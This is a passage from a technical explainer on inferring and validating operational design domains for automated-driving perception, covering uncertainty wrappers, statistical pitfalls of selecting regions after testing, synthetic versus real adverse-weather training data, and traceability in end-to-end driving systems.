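More than 99% of the test points that the method accepted were inside the known ODD. But with the threshold set for a 10% rate of wrongful exclusion, it accepted only 59% of the points inside the vertical part's ODD and 46% of those inside the horizontal part's. The 10% rate applies to conditions like those recorded, while the 59% and 46% also include points from large areas of the known ODDs where nothing was recorded.

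Christensen and colleagues also tested whether the method could leave a hole in the middle of a domain. The hole was the region where aircraft were within 300 feet of each other vertically and at most eight seconds from their closest approach. They compared the method with a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the anchors. The hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of the held-out points in the region. The kernel method accepted 4.2% when given no excluded points and 0.55% when given some.

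Driving data could have similar gaps. If a team has recorded heavy rain only by day and darkness only in dry weather, a convex hull of the recordings also contains moderate rain at dusk, which lies between the two. The kernel method would leave it out unless the team had recorded similar conditions.

The method works less well when the domain has more attributes. In an artificial domain with five attributes and 1,000 anchors, it accepted 86% of the points outside the domain at a fixed threshold of 0.5. A threshold calibrated on held-out records would be much closer to 1, but calibration limits only how often the method wrongly excludes points that belong in the domain. It doesn't guarantee that the method will exclude a dangerous condition that nobody has marked as excluded.

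Christensen and colleagues warn that the resulting domain shows where data are dense, not which conditions are safe. It includes unsafe conditions that appear in the recordings and excludes safe ones that don't. They see the domain as one piece of evidence in a safety case, meant to support experts' work rather than replace it.

To draw a boundary around the conditions where a detector succeeds, engineers have to group similar cases and estimate an error rate for each group, because any single miss is partly a matter of chance. If they instead used detected pedestrians as anchors and missed ones as excluded points, a detector that misses 2% of pedestrians everywhere would produce a domain with a hole around one pedestrian in 50, and another test set would put the holes in different places.

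### Splitting conditions by error rate

An uncertainty wrapper uses a decision tree whose splits separate cases where a model makes many errors from cases where it makes few. Kläs and Sembach introduced it in 2019 at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software research institute. The wrapper treats the model as a black box and takes in facts about the situation, such as rain, distance and dirt on the lens. The tree splits the cases by one fact at a time, for example "rain above 4 mm/h" and then "farther than 25 metres".

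Engineers then fix the tree and run a separate calibration dataset through it. In each final group, or leaf, they count the errors and calculate an upper bound on the error rate, much like the binomial bounds described earlier. If a leaf has 30 misses among 1,000 pedestrians, the measured miss rate is 3% and the upper bound at 99.9% confidence is about 5%. A team can build a domain from the leaves whose bounds are below its limit. A second part of the wrapper checks whether the vehicle is in the intended area, for instance by comparing its GPS position with the borders of Germany.

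Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, built a wrapper that uses a decision tree to estimate the uncertainty of a pedestrian detector in the CARLA simulator. The wrapper's inputs included the weather, the sun's position, and the pedestrian's distance and degree of occlusion. They trained the tree on 1.2 million cases with evenly varied weather, then calibrated it on 402,000 cases that followed ten years of German weather records.

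The estimate can jump when a pedestrian moves from 14.9 to 15.1 metres away, although the detector's real performance hardly changes. Gerber and colleagues tried five ways to smooth these jumps, but all five underestimated the error rate more than the plain tree did, which is a worse problem for a safety case than the jumps are. The best of them, which averages many trees, had a slightly better overall score, but the part of the score that measures overconfidence rose from less than 0.000001 to 0.059.

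Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, applied an uncertainty wrapper to a traffic-sign classifier. They added artificial rain, darkness, haze, dirt and other defects to images of German traffic signs. The classifier was wrong on 7.9% of single images. A majority vote over the images of a sign seen so far, up to ten, reduced this to 5.6% on average. The wrapper then picked out 65.9% of the cases and put their error rate at no more than 0.72%, with 99.9% confidence.

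That bound is probably too low. The calibration images came from only 392 physical signs, each shown in 28 artificial settings, and the calculation seems to have treated every image as a separate test. If each sign counts as one test, even making no errors on all 392 would show only that the error rate is below 1.7%.

This 65.9% would also be hard to write into an ODD. The most useful inputs were how often the classifier had given the same answer for earlier images of the sign and the wrapper's uncertainty estimates for those answers. A vehicle calculates these as it approaches a sign, so an operator can't look them up before a journey. Fraunhofer IESE's *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates* describes a project with the engineering firm IAV that applied a wrapper to an existing component.

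### Rules that people can read

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, wrote out the inferred ODD. They ran a publicly available object detector on images from BDD100K and recorded whether it made an error in each one. Their program took these results along with the dataset's labels for weather, scene type and time of day, and each image's brightness, contrast and sharpness. It sorted the images into ten groups, each built around a typical example, and learned a rule for each group that predicts whether the detector will fail. The rules are "fuzzy", so an image can belong partly to a group.

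Two of the ten groups were unreliable, one with dark, low-contrast images of city streets on clear nights and one with city streets on overcast days. Salvi and colleagues turned the other eight into an ODD in the format of ISO 34503. It covers city streets and motorways, by day or night, in clear, partly cloudy, overcast or snowy weather, with an exception for each unreliable group. One exception applies on clear city nights when brightness is 18.167, contrast 2.18 and clearness 0.12. Read literally, this exception would apply to almost no images, because almost none would match these values exactly. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that a single typical example may represent its group badly.

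"Reliable" is also relative here, because the estimated rate of misperceptions was still 23% with the two groups excluded. Salvi and colleagues put this figure into the safety-case template of Salay and colleagues, assuming a stopped car every 500 metres and, pessimistically, that every miss causes a crash. The result is 5.1 dangerous misses per 10,000 frames, or about 18 an hour at ten frames per second. No one would accept that rate, though Salvi and colleagues leave it to the user to decide what is acceptable.

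Salvi and colleagues also used the rules as an on-board monitor and tested it on new images from inside the inferred ODD. Misses of a stopped car ahead occurred in 0.5% of images. The monitor caught none of them, so it was no safer in these cases than a monitor that never raised an alarm, and it raised false alarms in 3.2% of images. A neural-network monitor caught most of these misses but raised false alarms in 77% of images. Salvi and colleagues argue that their monitor had little left to catch because the ODD already excludes the worst conditions.

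### Working back from a hazard

The search for ODD attributes can also start from what could go wrong. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) start with a hazard for a car that parks itself, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and use a fault tree to trace the events that could lead to it. They then identify conditions that might cause each event, including fog, the angle of the sun and the car's speed. These conditions become the attributes, so the ODD includes only attributes that someone can connect to harm.

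The first limits come from published guidance. A decision tree then refines them using records of simulated drives and produces a list of rules that put each combination of conditions inside or outside the ODD. The published list shows why someone has to check such output. For certain light and fog levels, one rule excludes all speeds above 43.79 km/h, while another includes speeds above 56.64 km/h when there is little rain, so the two conflict at 60 km/h in dry weather. If fog is measured as visibility in metres, as it is elsewhere in the paper, another pair of rules allows the car to drive at high speed in heavy rain when visibility is below 2,615 metres but not when it is better.

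No engineer would write such rules by hand. They may come from too few simulated drives in some combinations, or from an error in copying the tree. The work is a proof of concept. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance use the rules as an illustration and don't give their error rates.

### Restricting the domain on the road

The same car is meant to keep estimating its safety while it drives. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance put the causes from the fault tree into a Bayesian network, a model of how the probability of one event depends on others. The network takes in the current weather, light and speed, and estimates of how complete the training data are and how uncertain the detector is. It outputs a confidence score, which the car could use to decide whether to continue. Experts supply most of the starting probabilities, so the score at first largely reflects their opinions.

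A vehicle can sometimes slow down instead of stopping when conditions get worse. With the reaction times and braking used earlier, the pedestrian detector's vehicle needs 33 metres to confirm a pedestrian and stop from 50 km/h, but only 15 metres from 30 km/h. If spray makes the detector unreliable beyond 20 metres, the vehicle is outside its domain at 50 km/h but inside it at 30 km/h. *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) demonstrates a simple version, in which the vehicle drives fast when its perception network is confident and slows down when the network is uncertain. This does not help when the network is confident but wrong, such as when it classifies a pedestrian in a dark coat as part of a hedge.

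The vehicle also has to detect what conditions it is in. Halin and colleagues trained models to estimate a range of plausible weather values from camera images in the CARLA simulator. A range is sensible because two kinds of weather can produce almost identical images. Their method then compares the estimated conditions with domains where engineers have already shown that the system is safe. But all nine models were overconfident, so the true weather fell outside the predicted range more often than it should have.

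### Regions that pass by luck

Any method that keeps the regions with the best test results will keep some that did well by chance. Suppose a team divides the conditions into 200 regions and tests the detector on 100 pedestrians in each. The detector has the same 2% chance of missing each pedestrian in every region. The chance of no misses in a region is then 0.98^100, or 13.3%, so about 27 of the 200 regions will have no misses.

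If the team makes these 27 regions its ODD, it has 2,700 tests without a miss. By the rule of three, that would show a miss rate below 0.11%. The true rate is 2%, 18 times as high. The calculation is invalid because the team chose the regions after seeing the results.

As with suspected error slices, the remedy is to settle on a boundary and then test it with new data. Another 100 pedestrians in each of the 27 regions should produce about 54 misses, which would show that the boundary was wrong. If the team then redraws the boundary to avoid those 54 misses, the second dataset has become part of the search, and the team needs a third to test the new boundary.

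Selection does work when miss rates differ between regions. Suppose the detector misses 1% of pedestrians in 100 good regions and 5% in 100 bad ones. About 37 of the good regions will have no misses in the test data, and probably at most one of the bad regions will. Keeping only the regions with no misses gives the team a better domain, though its true miss rate is about 1%, not zero. It also excludes about 63 good regions that had a miss by chance, which larger samples would make easier to distinguish from the bad ones.

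Uncertainty wrappers avoid most of this problem by using separate data to calibrate the tree. A team that then keeps only the leaves with low bounds is selecting again, but a high confidence level reduces the number of leaves that pass by luck. If 200 leaves were exactly at the permitted error rate, about ten would pass a test at 95% confidence, and the expected number at 99.9% would be 0.2. The higher confidence level requires more data: for a 3% limit, each leaf needs 227 failure-free tests instead of 99.

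### Retraining moves the boundary

An inferred domain applies only to one version of a model. In the earlier invented comparison, adding images of rainy nights to the training set reduced the detector's miss rate on rainy nights from 10% to 3%, but raised it from 2.0% to 2.4% in all other conditions. If the highest acceptable miss rate is 3%, retraining adds rainy nights to the detector's domain, but if it is 2.2%, retraining leaves the domain empty because both rates are now above the limit.

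The conditions that matter can change too. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) applied wrappers to models for blood samples and found that different factors drove each model's uncertainty. The models recognised different kinds of cell, so this finding is only indirect evidence about two versions of the same detector. Weyns and Andersson note that changes to a system can remove areas from its ODD as well as add them.

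Every change to the boundary must also be carried through to the people and documents that depend on it. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which is about railways, notes that if a model needs retraining because its input data have drifted, the ODD also needs change management, which is "costly and long". Salvi and colleagues' program can update its rules one image at a time, so a team doesn't have to start again after each retraining. But the existing rules describe the old detector's failures, so they remain partly wrong until the program has processed enough results from the new one.

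A team can avoid much of this by keeping the approved ODD fixed and requiring each new model to pass in all of it. If the new model also does well somewhere outside the ODD, the team can treat that area as a candidate for a later extension and test the model there separately.

### Is such a domain circular, or too ragged to use?

One objection is that defining the ODD by success makes the safety claim true by definition. If the ODD is wherever the detector works, then every detector works in its ODD, however bad it is. Wiesbrock describes the ODD as the boundaries within which a system is required to work, and those requirements can't be derived from test results.

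The objection holds if the team moves the boundary whenever the detector fails. It is much weaker if the team freezes the boundary and tests it on new data, because the claim can then turn out to be false. But the frozen domain may still be too small to be useful, since a team could shrink it until even a poor detector passes, for example by limiting a shuttle to sunny mornings. The team therefore also needs a requirement based on the service, such as running on 95% of winter days, and should report how much of the target operational domain (TOD) the inferred domain covers.

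Raggedness is the more serious practical problem. If a vehicle has a 2% chance of leaving its domain in any given minute, it will complete only 67% of 20-minute trips without having to slow down, stop or hand over control. Some boundaries also depend on things nobody can check in advance, such as image contrast. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a study of aircraft landing, notes that the limits of the whole system do not always match the limits of the data relevant to its learned part. It adds that engineers usually choose machine learning because they cannot fully specify the domain.

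A person can smooth the boundary. If a tree accepts rain up to 8.1 mm/h on lit streets and up to 5.3 mm/h on unlit ones, the team might write "up to 5 mm/h" for both. This excludes some usable conditions but adds none, so the earlier evidence still applies, provided the tree has no exclusions at lower rain rates. If the team instead includes a narrow band of brightness that the tree excluded, because the exception is impractical, it has to test the detector in that band and show that the errors there are tolerable. Engineers can then use the inferred domain as a draft to find where the written limits are too generous or too strict.

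### Tesla's hours and Waymo's snow

Tesla limits the hours of its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, at least partly because of weaknesses in the cars' perception. According to Potter, in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night* (2026), the service began in June 2025 with rides from 6 a.m. to midnight. Tesla later moved the end of service to 10 p.m., then extended it to 11 p.m. in October 2026. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the main remaining problem was avoiding pets that are hard to see at night, such as grey kittens on grey tarmac.

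The closing time is easy to enforce but a crude substitute for the condition Musk described. In early October it is dark in Austin by about 8 p.m., so before the extension the cars were already driving in the dark for two hours each night. An 11 p.m. limit allows about two and a half hours of driving after sunset in June and five and a half in December. The limit makes encounters with animals in the dark less frequent but doesn't rule them out. An ODD can't exclude kittens for the same reason it can't exclude reflective strips. Musk also named a type of failure but gave no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell why 11 p.m. is acceptable and midnight is not.

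Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, describes the opposite order for snow. It starts with a condition it wants to add and then gathers evidence for it. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) sets out four steps:

1. Engineers divide "snow" into more specific conditions, from a light dusting to a whiteout and from slush to ice. They have driven tens of thousands of miles in places such as Michigan's Upper Peninsula.
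2. They adapt the system, for instance with heated sensors and software that tells snow, slush and ice apart.
3. They test it on public roads, on closed courses where the car can lose traction safely, and in simulation.
4. They open the service with rules on when vehicles may operate in local conditions.

The cars also restrict themselves while driving. When they detect poor traction, they slow down, brake differently, and share their measurements with the other cars in the city.

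Waymo avoids the circularity problem by naming the condition before it has the results. The boundary can still end up based on performance, since the rules in the fourth step presumably depend on which kinds of snow the cars handled well in the third. The post is Waymo's account of its own method and gives no pass marks, miss rates or snowfall limits.

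## Can more data, real or synthetic, close a gap in coverage?

More data can narrow a gap in coverage, but real examples of the missing condition usually help more than synthetic ones. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, synthetic images sometimes improved a detector considerably and sometimes did not improve its performance in the condition they imitated. A team has to test the detector on real images to find out whether the synthetic ones helped.

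In the invented results given earlier, the pedestrian detector misses 15% of pedestrians on rainy nights, against a limit of 3%. The team can remove rainy nights from the ODD or try to lower the miss rate by adding data.

### Search, label, retrain, test again

The team should first check whether a lack of training data is the problem. *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps* (Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes conditions with too few test images to judge the model from conditions where the model clearly falls short. The first kind needs more test data, while the second may need more training data. But extra training examples can't help the model detect a pedestrian who isn't visible in the image because it was too dark.

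A team can retrain the detector on a quarter, a half and then all of the rainy-night images it already has. If the miss rate is still falling at the end, more images will probably help, though it may take a great many. If each doubling cuts the miss rate by a fifth, going from 15% to 3% takes about seven doublings, or nearly 150 times as many images.

Pedestrians on rainy nights are rare in a fleet's recordings, so the team searches by clock time and wiper signal and keeps the matching clips. To find things no instrument records, such as umbrellas, the team can search for images whose embeddings are similar to those of a few known examples. People then label the pedestrians, and the team retrains the detector on the old and new images.

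The team needs to test the retrained detector on rainy-night drives that supplied no training images. It also needs to test the detector in the other eight combinations of light and rain, in case it got worse there. If the detector fails and the team retrains it, the final test needs drives that no earlier round has used.

### What real examples add

In *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, a study from Bosch, Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025) compared the effects of adding different kinds of bad weather to the training data. They trained an object detector on clear images from ACDC, a public dataset of driving in bad conditions, plus ACDC's real images of one other condition. The table gives average precision in percent.

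| Added to clear images | Tested in fog | In rain | At night | In snow | In clear weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 44.6 | 31.9 | 21.8 | 39.8 | 32.3 |
| Rain | 51.1 | 35.9 | 21.5 | 41.0 | 31.7 |
| Night | 46.2 | 32.4 | 24.5 | 37.4 | 32.0 |
| Snow | 51.4 | 34.2 | 21.8 | 44.5 | 31.9 |
| All four | 53.0 | 36.1 | 25.6 | 47.0 | 32.3 |

For rain, night and snow, adding more images of the same condition helped more than adding images of any other single condition. For fog, rain images and snow images each helped more than fog images. The fog images contain fewer difficult objects, which may be why the detector learned less from them. Filling the emptiest cell of a coverage table may therefore not add the most useful images. The additions hardly changed the scores in clear weather.

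Labelling is often the bottleneck, and a large model can do much of it. In *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, Gohari, Mehr and Eskandarian (2026) used SAM3, a foundation model that finds objects named in a text prompt, to label about 155,000 frames from their own test car. They then trained YOLOv8, a standard detector fast enough to run in a vehicle, on those labels. YOLOv8's mean average precision rose from 34.2% to 50.2% when averaged over 24 combinations of route and difficult weather or light, and from 16.8% to 45.5% in fog on the highway.

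These gains probably overstate the effect of the weather data. The original YOLOv8 had learned from general photographs, so some of the improvement may come from training on images from this car's cameras and roads. The largest gain, 32.7 points, was in direct sunlight on residential streets. A control detector trained on the same number of ordinary daytime frames would have separated the two effects. The 750 hand-labelled test frames also came from the same recordings as the training frames, which were half a second apart, so a test frame could be nearly identical to a training frame. There was no test on other roads or with another car, where a loss might have appeared.

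SAM3's labels were also worst where the detector most needed improvement. SAM3 scored only 26.8% on unlit highways. When it misses a pedestrian, that person is counted as background in the training data, and the detector learns to ignore similar people. To reduce this problem, *WILD SAM* (Khatounabadi, 2026) filters out doubtful automatic labels and adds simulated data, and it reports gains in average precision of up to 13%.

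### Rendered, translated and generated scenes

Synthetic images come from three main kinds of software:

- A rendering engine such as CARLA draws a scene from three-dimensional models. It supplies exact labels and can replay the same traffic in rain or at night, but its pictures often look artificial.
- An image translator starts from a real photograph and changes the weather or light. The street and the labels stay real, so it can add fog to a recorded pedestrian but no new pedestrian.
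- A generative model produces a new image or video from a text prompt, usually with a map of where the road and the vehicles should be. It offers the most variety, but it may distort or leave out objects that the labels say are present.

Shapiro and colleagues tried versions of all three, always together with the real clear images. Averaged over all conditions, a detector trained with rendered scenes scored 29.9%. Adding versions repainted by a generative model gave 20.6% with one model and 29.5% with another. Translated photographs gave 33.0%, but simple filters that darken an image or draw rain streaks on it gave 32.5% with far less effort. Real bad-weather images gave 36.4%.

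### What synthetic examples add

In a second experiment, Shapiro and colleagues combined the filters with translated and generated images, about five synthetic images for each real bad-weather image in ACDC. The task was to label every pixel. The table shows the change in mean IoU, in percentage points, compared with training on clear images alone.

| Added to clear images | Fog | Rain | Night | Snow | Clear |
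|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple filters | −0.16 | +0.86 | +2.80 | +0.82 | −0.37 |
| Combined synthetic set | −0.13 | +0.33 | +2.67 | +0.88 | +3.15 |
| Real bad-weather images | +2.05 | +3.70 | +4.31 | +5.57 | +0.25 |

At night, the synthetic set produced about 60% of the gain that real images did, but it produced less than a fifth in snow and rain and none in fog. Filters alone did about as well as the synthetic set in all four bad conditions. The synthetic set's overall gain was 1.39 points, but its largest effect was in clear weather, where there was no gap to fill.

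Generated video has produced better results. In *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams*, an NVIDIA project, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a lane detector on 2,000 real clips, then added one generated clip for each real one. The detector's F1 score rose from 0.458 to 0.506 in rain and from 0.524 to 0.572 in fog. Simple filters achieved a little over half of each gain. The benefit shrank as real data grew. With one generated clip for every two real ones, the relative gain in fog fell from 9.4% at 2,000 real clips to 2.4% at 20,000.

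Too much synthetic data can also reduce a model's overall performance. When Ren and colleagues trained an object detector on the Waymo Open dataset with equal numbers of real and generated clips, its score in extreme weather rose from 0.468 to 0.478, but its overall score fell from 0.446 to 0.439. With half as many generated clips, both scores rose.

NVIDIA trained its generator on about 20,000 hours of real driving, selected partly by weather and light. In one test, adding generated clips to 1,000 real ones helped a detector about as much as a 9.3-fold increase in real clips, but the generated clips took their road layouts from another labelled dataset of real driving. The method therefore lets a detector with few real clips benefit from a large real collection, but it helps less with conditions that the large collection also lacks.

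Physics-based fog simulation doesn't need such a collection, but its results on real fog were weaker. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, Mohamed and Huang (2026) added fog to 270,000 clear images from Waymo. On real fog, a detector scored 0.065 when trained on the clear originals, 0.063 when trained on fog of a single density, and 0.059 when trained on mixed densities. All three scores are very low, partly because the real images came from a different camera and country.

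They then trained the fog detectors further on part of a set of 1,140 real foggy images. With standard settings, the detectors scored 0.245 and 0.249, worse than the 0.255 of a real-only detector, which was trained without synthetic fog. Making the training steps ten times larger raised the scores to 0.257 and 0.261. A detector trained first on an older synthetic set of only 7,481 images scored 0.267, the best result and 0.012 above the real-only detector. This gain may be overstated, because Mohamed and Huang compared the step sizes on the test images and seem to have left the real-only detector at its original setting.

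The test also has to include the conditions that the added data is meant to cover. *RailSyn* (2026), a method for detecting obstacles on railways, added 200 synthetic bad-weather images to 398 real ones and scored 73.1%, against 72.6% for simple filters. The test images were clean, so the result suggests that the synthetic images did no harm but can't show that they helped in bad weather.

### Measuring the gap between simulated and real images

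How real a synthetic image looks is a poor guide to its value as training data. In 440 comparisons, people preferred Mohamed and Huang's synthetic fog to the older kind 93% of the time, but it was no better for training detectors.

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) replaces the human viewer with a neural network that turns each image into a list of features. It compares the average *μ* and the spread *Σ* of those features in the real set *r* and the synthetic set *s*:

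*FID = |μᵣ − μₛ|² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σₛ − 2(ΣᵣΣₛ)^½)*

*Tr* is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. FID is roughly zero when the two sets of images have identical distributions of features. *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* (2026) uses FID, among other measures, to compare test images with real rainy images from BDD100K. But FID describes whole collections, and a small distance doesn't guarantee that a particular detector will behave the same way on both sets.

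A more direct measure is the detector's performance on matched real and synthetic scenes. However, a detector can score equally well on both while using different cues. For example, it may recognise a real pedestrian by the legs and a rendered one by an unnaturally sharp outline. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) therefore checks whether a model relies on similar parts of the two images. *C-DFF* (2026) adds a comparison in terms of concepts that people can name.

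Few studies trace how a difference in the images affects the vehicle. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies, of which 107 measured perception or sensor data and 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions. Only three measured perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes together, and measuring all four still does not establish that a flaw in the images changed the result of a test.

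### Why a synthetic test needs stronger evidence

A team can train on synthetic images without first proving that they are realistic, because a test on real data will show whether they helped, but a synthetic test set has no such check. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, a simulator that is too easy gives false confidence, and one with strange artefacts produces failures that would not happen on the road.

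In the fog study, a team that tested only on synthetic fog would probably have chosen the wrong detector. The clear-weather detector's score fell noticeably on synthetic fog, while both fog-trained detectors scored about 0.319. On real fog, the clear-weather detector scored slightly higher than the other two.

Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026) examined the same problem for drones in *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* In one case, four models were tested on finding debris on roads in 76 real and 200 synthetic images. All four scored lower on the synthetic images, but the same model came first on both sets. In the other, four detectors were tested on finding vehicles and people in 1,610 real and 446 synthetic images. All four scored higher on the synthetic images, but a different detector came first, and three of the six pairwise rankings reversed. The synthetic images had too few small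 objects. Zhi and colleagues did not calculate the uncertainty of the second set of rankings, so some of the reversals may be due to chance.

The loop that Moustafa and colleagues propose has this risk. It generates test images for combinations of ODD attributes, finds where the model does badly, and produces new training images with the same pipeline. The synthetic data therefore targets known weaknesses instead of being added everywhere. But a model can learn the generator's quirks and do better on the generated test images without improving on the road. They present a concept without experiments, so how often this would happen is unknown.

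### Showing that a synthetic test predicts the road

The demonstration needs pairs. The team records real encounters, recreates each one synthetically, and runs the same detector on both. These are invented results for 1,000 encounters on rainy nights:

| | Found in the real image | Missed in the real image |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the synthetic image | 952 | 18 |
| Missed in the synthetic image | 18 | 12 |

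The detector's miss rate is 3% in both sets, and its answers on the two sets agree 96% of the time, but the synthetic test caught only 12 of the 30 real misses. Suppose engineers retrained the detector until it found everyone in the synthetic images, and its answers changed only for the 30 cases it had missed there. The synthetic miss rate would fall to zero, but the real one would still be 1.8%. The two rates can therefore match for one version of the detector and differ once engineers use the synthetic test to improve it.

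Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend publishing the full table, with both kinds of disagreement, and including cases close to the pass mark. The pairs must be independent of the data used to build or tune the generator. How much agreement is enough depends on the claim. *MLPerf Automotive* (2025) uses synthetic scenes to measure how fast hardware runs a model, so it was enough to check that processing times were similar on real data. That check would not support a claim about missed pedestrians.

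Pairs can also make a small real test more precise. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite a method called Sim2Val, which uses the paired results to correct a much larger synthetic test. With unlimited synthetic tests, the number of real encounters needed for a given precision falls by a fraction of about *ρ*², where *ρ* is the correlation between real and synthetic misses. In the table, *ρ* is 0.38, so the reduction is only about 15%; if *ρ* were 0.9, it would be 81%.

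Validating a synthetic test is harder for rare conditions because it requires real failures. To show with 95% confidence that the synthetic test reproduces at least 95% of real misses, the team needs 59 real misses by the failure-free formula, and the test must reproduce all of them. A detector that misses 3% of pedestrians produces 59 misses in about 2,000 encounters. A detector that misses 0.1% takes about 59,000 encounters, roughly 20 times the 2,995 needed to test the 0.1% limit directly.

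The team could collect failures faster with a weaker detector, but that detector may fail for different reasons. The team could also compare real and synthetic images in common conditions, such as rain by day and dry nights, and assume that any agreement extends to rainy nights. Under United Nations guidelines on testing automated vehicles, developers should justify any such extension, and neither common condition includes wet asphalt reflecting headlights. A test track with sprinklers would provide some real rainy-night images to pair with synthetic ones, but only of streets and people that can be staged.

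A generator that passes can be used for many tests, which may justify the effort. But the evidence comes from particular versions of the detector, the camera and the generator. If any of them changes, the team has to decide which comparisons still hold and record new real pairs for the rest.

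## What happens to traceability in end-to-end and foundation-model driving systems?

In an end-to-end driving system, engineers can still trace the ODD to recorded driving and to tests of the whole vehicle, but they lose many of the links in between. For example, the system may have no separate pedestrian detector whose miss rate they can measure. If the developer starts from a foundation model, a large model already trained on broad data, the developer may also be unable to list all the data the system learned from. Engineers keep more traceability if the system still outputs detected objects that testers can check.

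The running example has so far been a modular system, in which one network finds pedestrians and separate software predicts their movements and plans a path. In an end-to-end version, engineers train one network, or several joined together, to turn video into a path, usually by imitating recorded human driving. Suppose the vehicle fails to slow for a person in a dark coat on a rainy night. In the modular system, an engineer can check whether the detector reported a pedestrian, which shows whether the fault lies in the detector or the planner. With the end-to-end system, the engineer may have only the video and the path to examine.

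An end-to-end system that learns by imitation doesn't need pedestrians labeled in its training recordings, because the human driver's path serves as the correct answer. The developer may therefore not know how many pedestrians the recordings contain. All parts of the system also train together, so adding recordings of rainy nights can change how the vehicle merges in sunshine. In a modular system, engineers could retrain the detector alone without changing how the planner responds to a given list of objects.

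### How four developers build their systems

"End-to-end" describes how a system is trained, not how it is structured, as Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov points out in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Training uses errors in the final path to adjust every part of the system, but the system can still have distinct parts.

*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a foundation model with three parts. An encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. A vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside an otherwise clear lane. A decoder uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to plan the path. Waymo trains large versions of these models, then trains smaller ones that run in the car to imitate them, so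 the smaller ones need their own tests.

Waymo's system also outputs objects, their attributes and the road layout in explicit form. Engineers who know what was in a scene can check whether the encoder found it. But the encoder also passes the decoder embeddings, whose format it learned in training, so the decoder could brake for a pedestrian missing from the object list or ignore one on it. A miss rate for the list is useful evidence about the vehicle's perception, but it doesn't cover everything the decoder acts on.

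In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025), the company's head of AI, said Tesla's network takes in raw video and produces driving actions with no explicit perception step. Engineers can prompt the same network to output objects, traffic signs, occupied space or an explanation in words. Elluswamy called these outputs auxiliary and said only the control actions matter in the car.

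NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that writes a short explanation of its next action, then predicts a path for the next six seconds. Its larger successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, also names the manoeuvre and can link its answers to parts of the camera image. NVIDIA licenses Alpamayo 2 Super for others to adapt and deploy commercially.

Shirouzu of Reuters reported in July 2026 that Wayve's system produces a "safety map" of the traffic and identifies safe paths. Nissan plans to use the system in a van in the year ending March 2028. Nissan's technology chief called it the "most advanced" but said it was difficult to see how it makes decisions.

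*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates outputs that engineers use only during training from those still available while the vehicle drives. The difference affects traceability because a car can't monitor an output that its developer removed before release.

Some developers add a second system that checks the first. NVIDIA pairs its end-to-end software with a parallel "classical" safety system, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Aligns Open Reasoning Models and DRIVE Hyperion*. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a layer that tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Because such a layer has a stated function, engineers can write requirements for it and test it. But it can reject a path that leads into a pedestrian only if something has detected the pedestrian.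 Waymo calls the layer independent, yet in its 2025 description the decoder that plans the paths also produces signals for validating them. If the shared models miss a pedestrian, the planner could propose a path into that pedestrian and the checking layer could fail to reject it.

### Which links survive

The table follows the chain from the ODD to test results for the urban vehicle in the running example.

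| Link | Modular system | End-to-end system | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD to vehicle requirement | Stop for pedestrians in up to 7.6 mm/h of rain | The same | Survives |
| Vehicle requirement to perception requirement | Miss no more than 3% of pedestrians within 40 m | Possible only if the system outputs objects | Weakens or breaks |
| ODD to driving data | Labelled pedestrians in each stratum | Hours of driving in each stratum, often without boxes | Weakens |
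| ODD to pretraining data | Often a documented set of photographs | Often data that the developer cannot list | Usually breaks |
| ODD to test set | Images sorted by light and rain | Drives or simulated scenes sorted by light and rain | Survives |
| Test set to result | Misses counted against labelled boxes | Collisions, near misses, or distance from a human driver's path | Weakens |
| Failure to training data | A search of the detector's dataset | A search of everything the system learned from | Weakens or breaks |

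Traceability in modular systems was never complete either. Many detectors start from networks pretrained on general photographs, and a full list of training images doesn't show which ones produced a particular missed detection. But the developer has a limited dataset to search and can compare the miss rate before and after each change.

The result of a whole-vehicle test is harder to apply to a new place than the result of a separate detector test. Suppose the system fails to recognise 10% of pedestrians on rainy nights, but in 80% of encounters a car ahead brakes first and the vehicle stops behind it. The vehicle then fails in only 2% of encounters. On a quiet street with no car ahead, it would fail in 10%. A separate detector would have missed 10% of pedestrians on both streets, so testing it on the first would have revealed the risk on the second.

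### Data that nobody in the project can list

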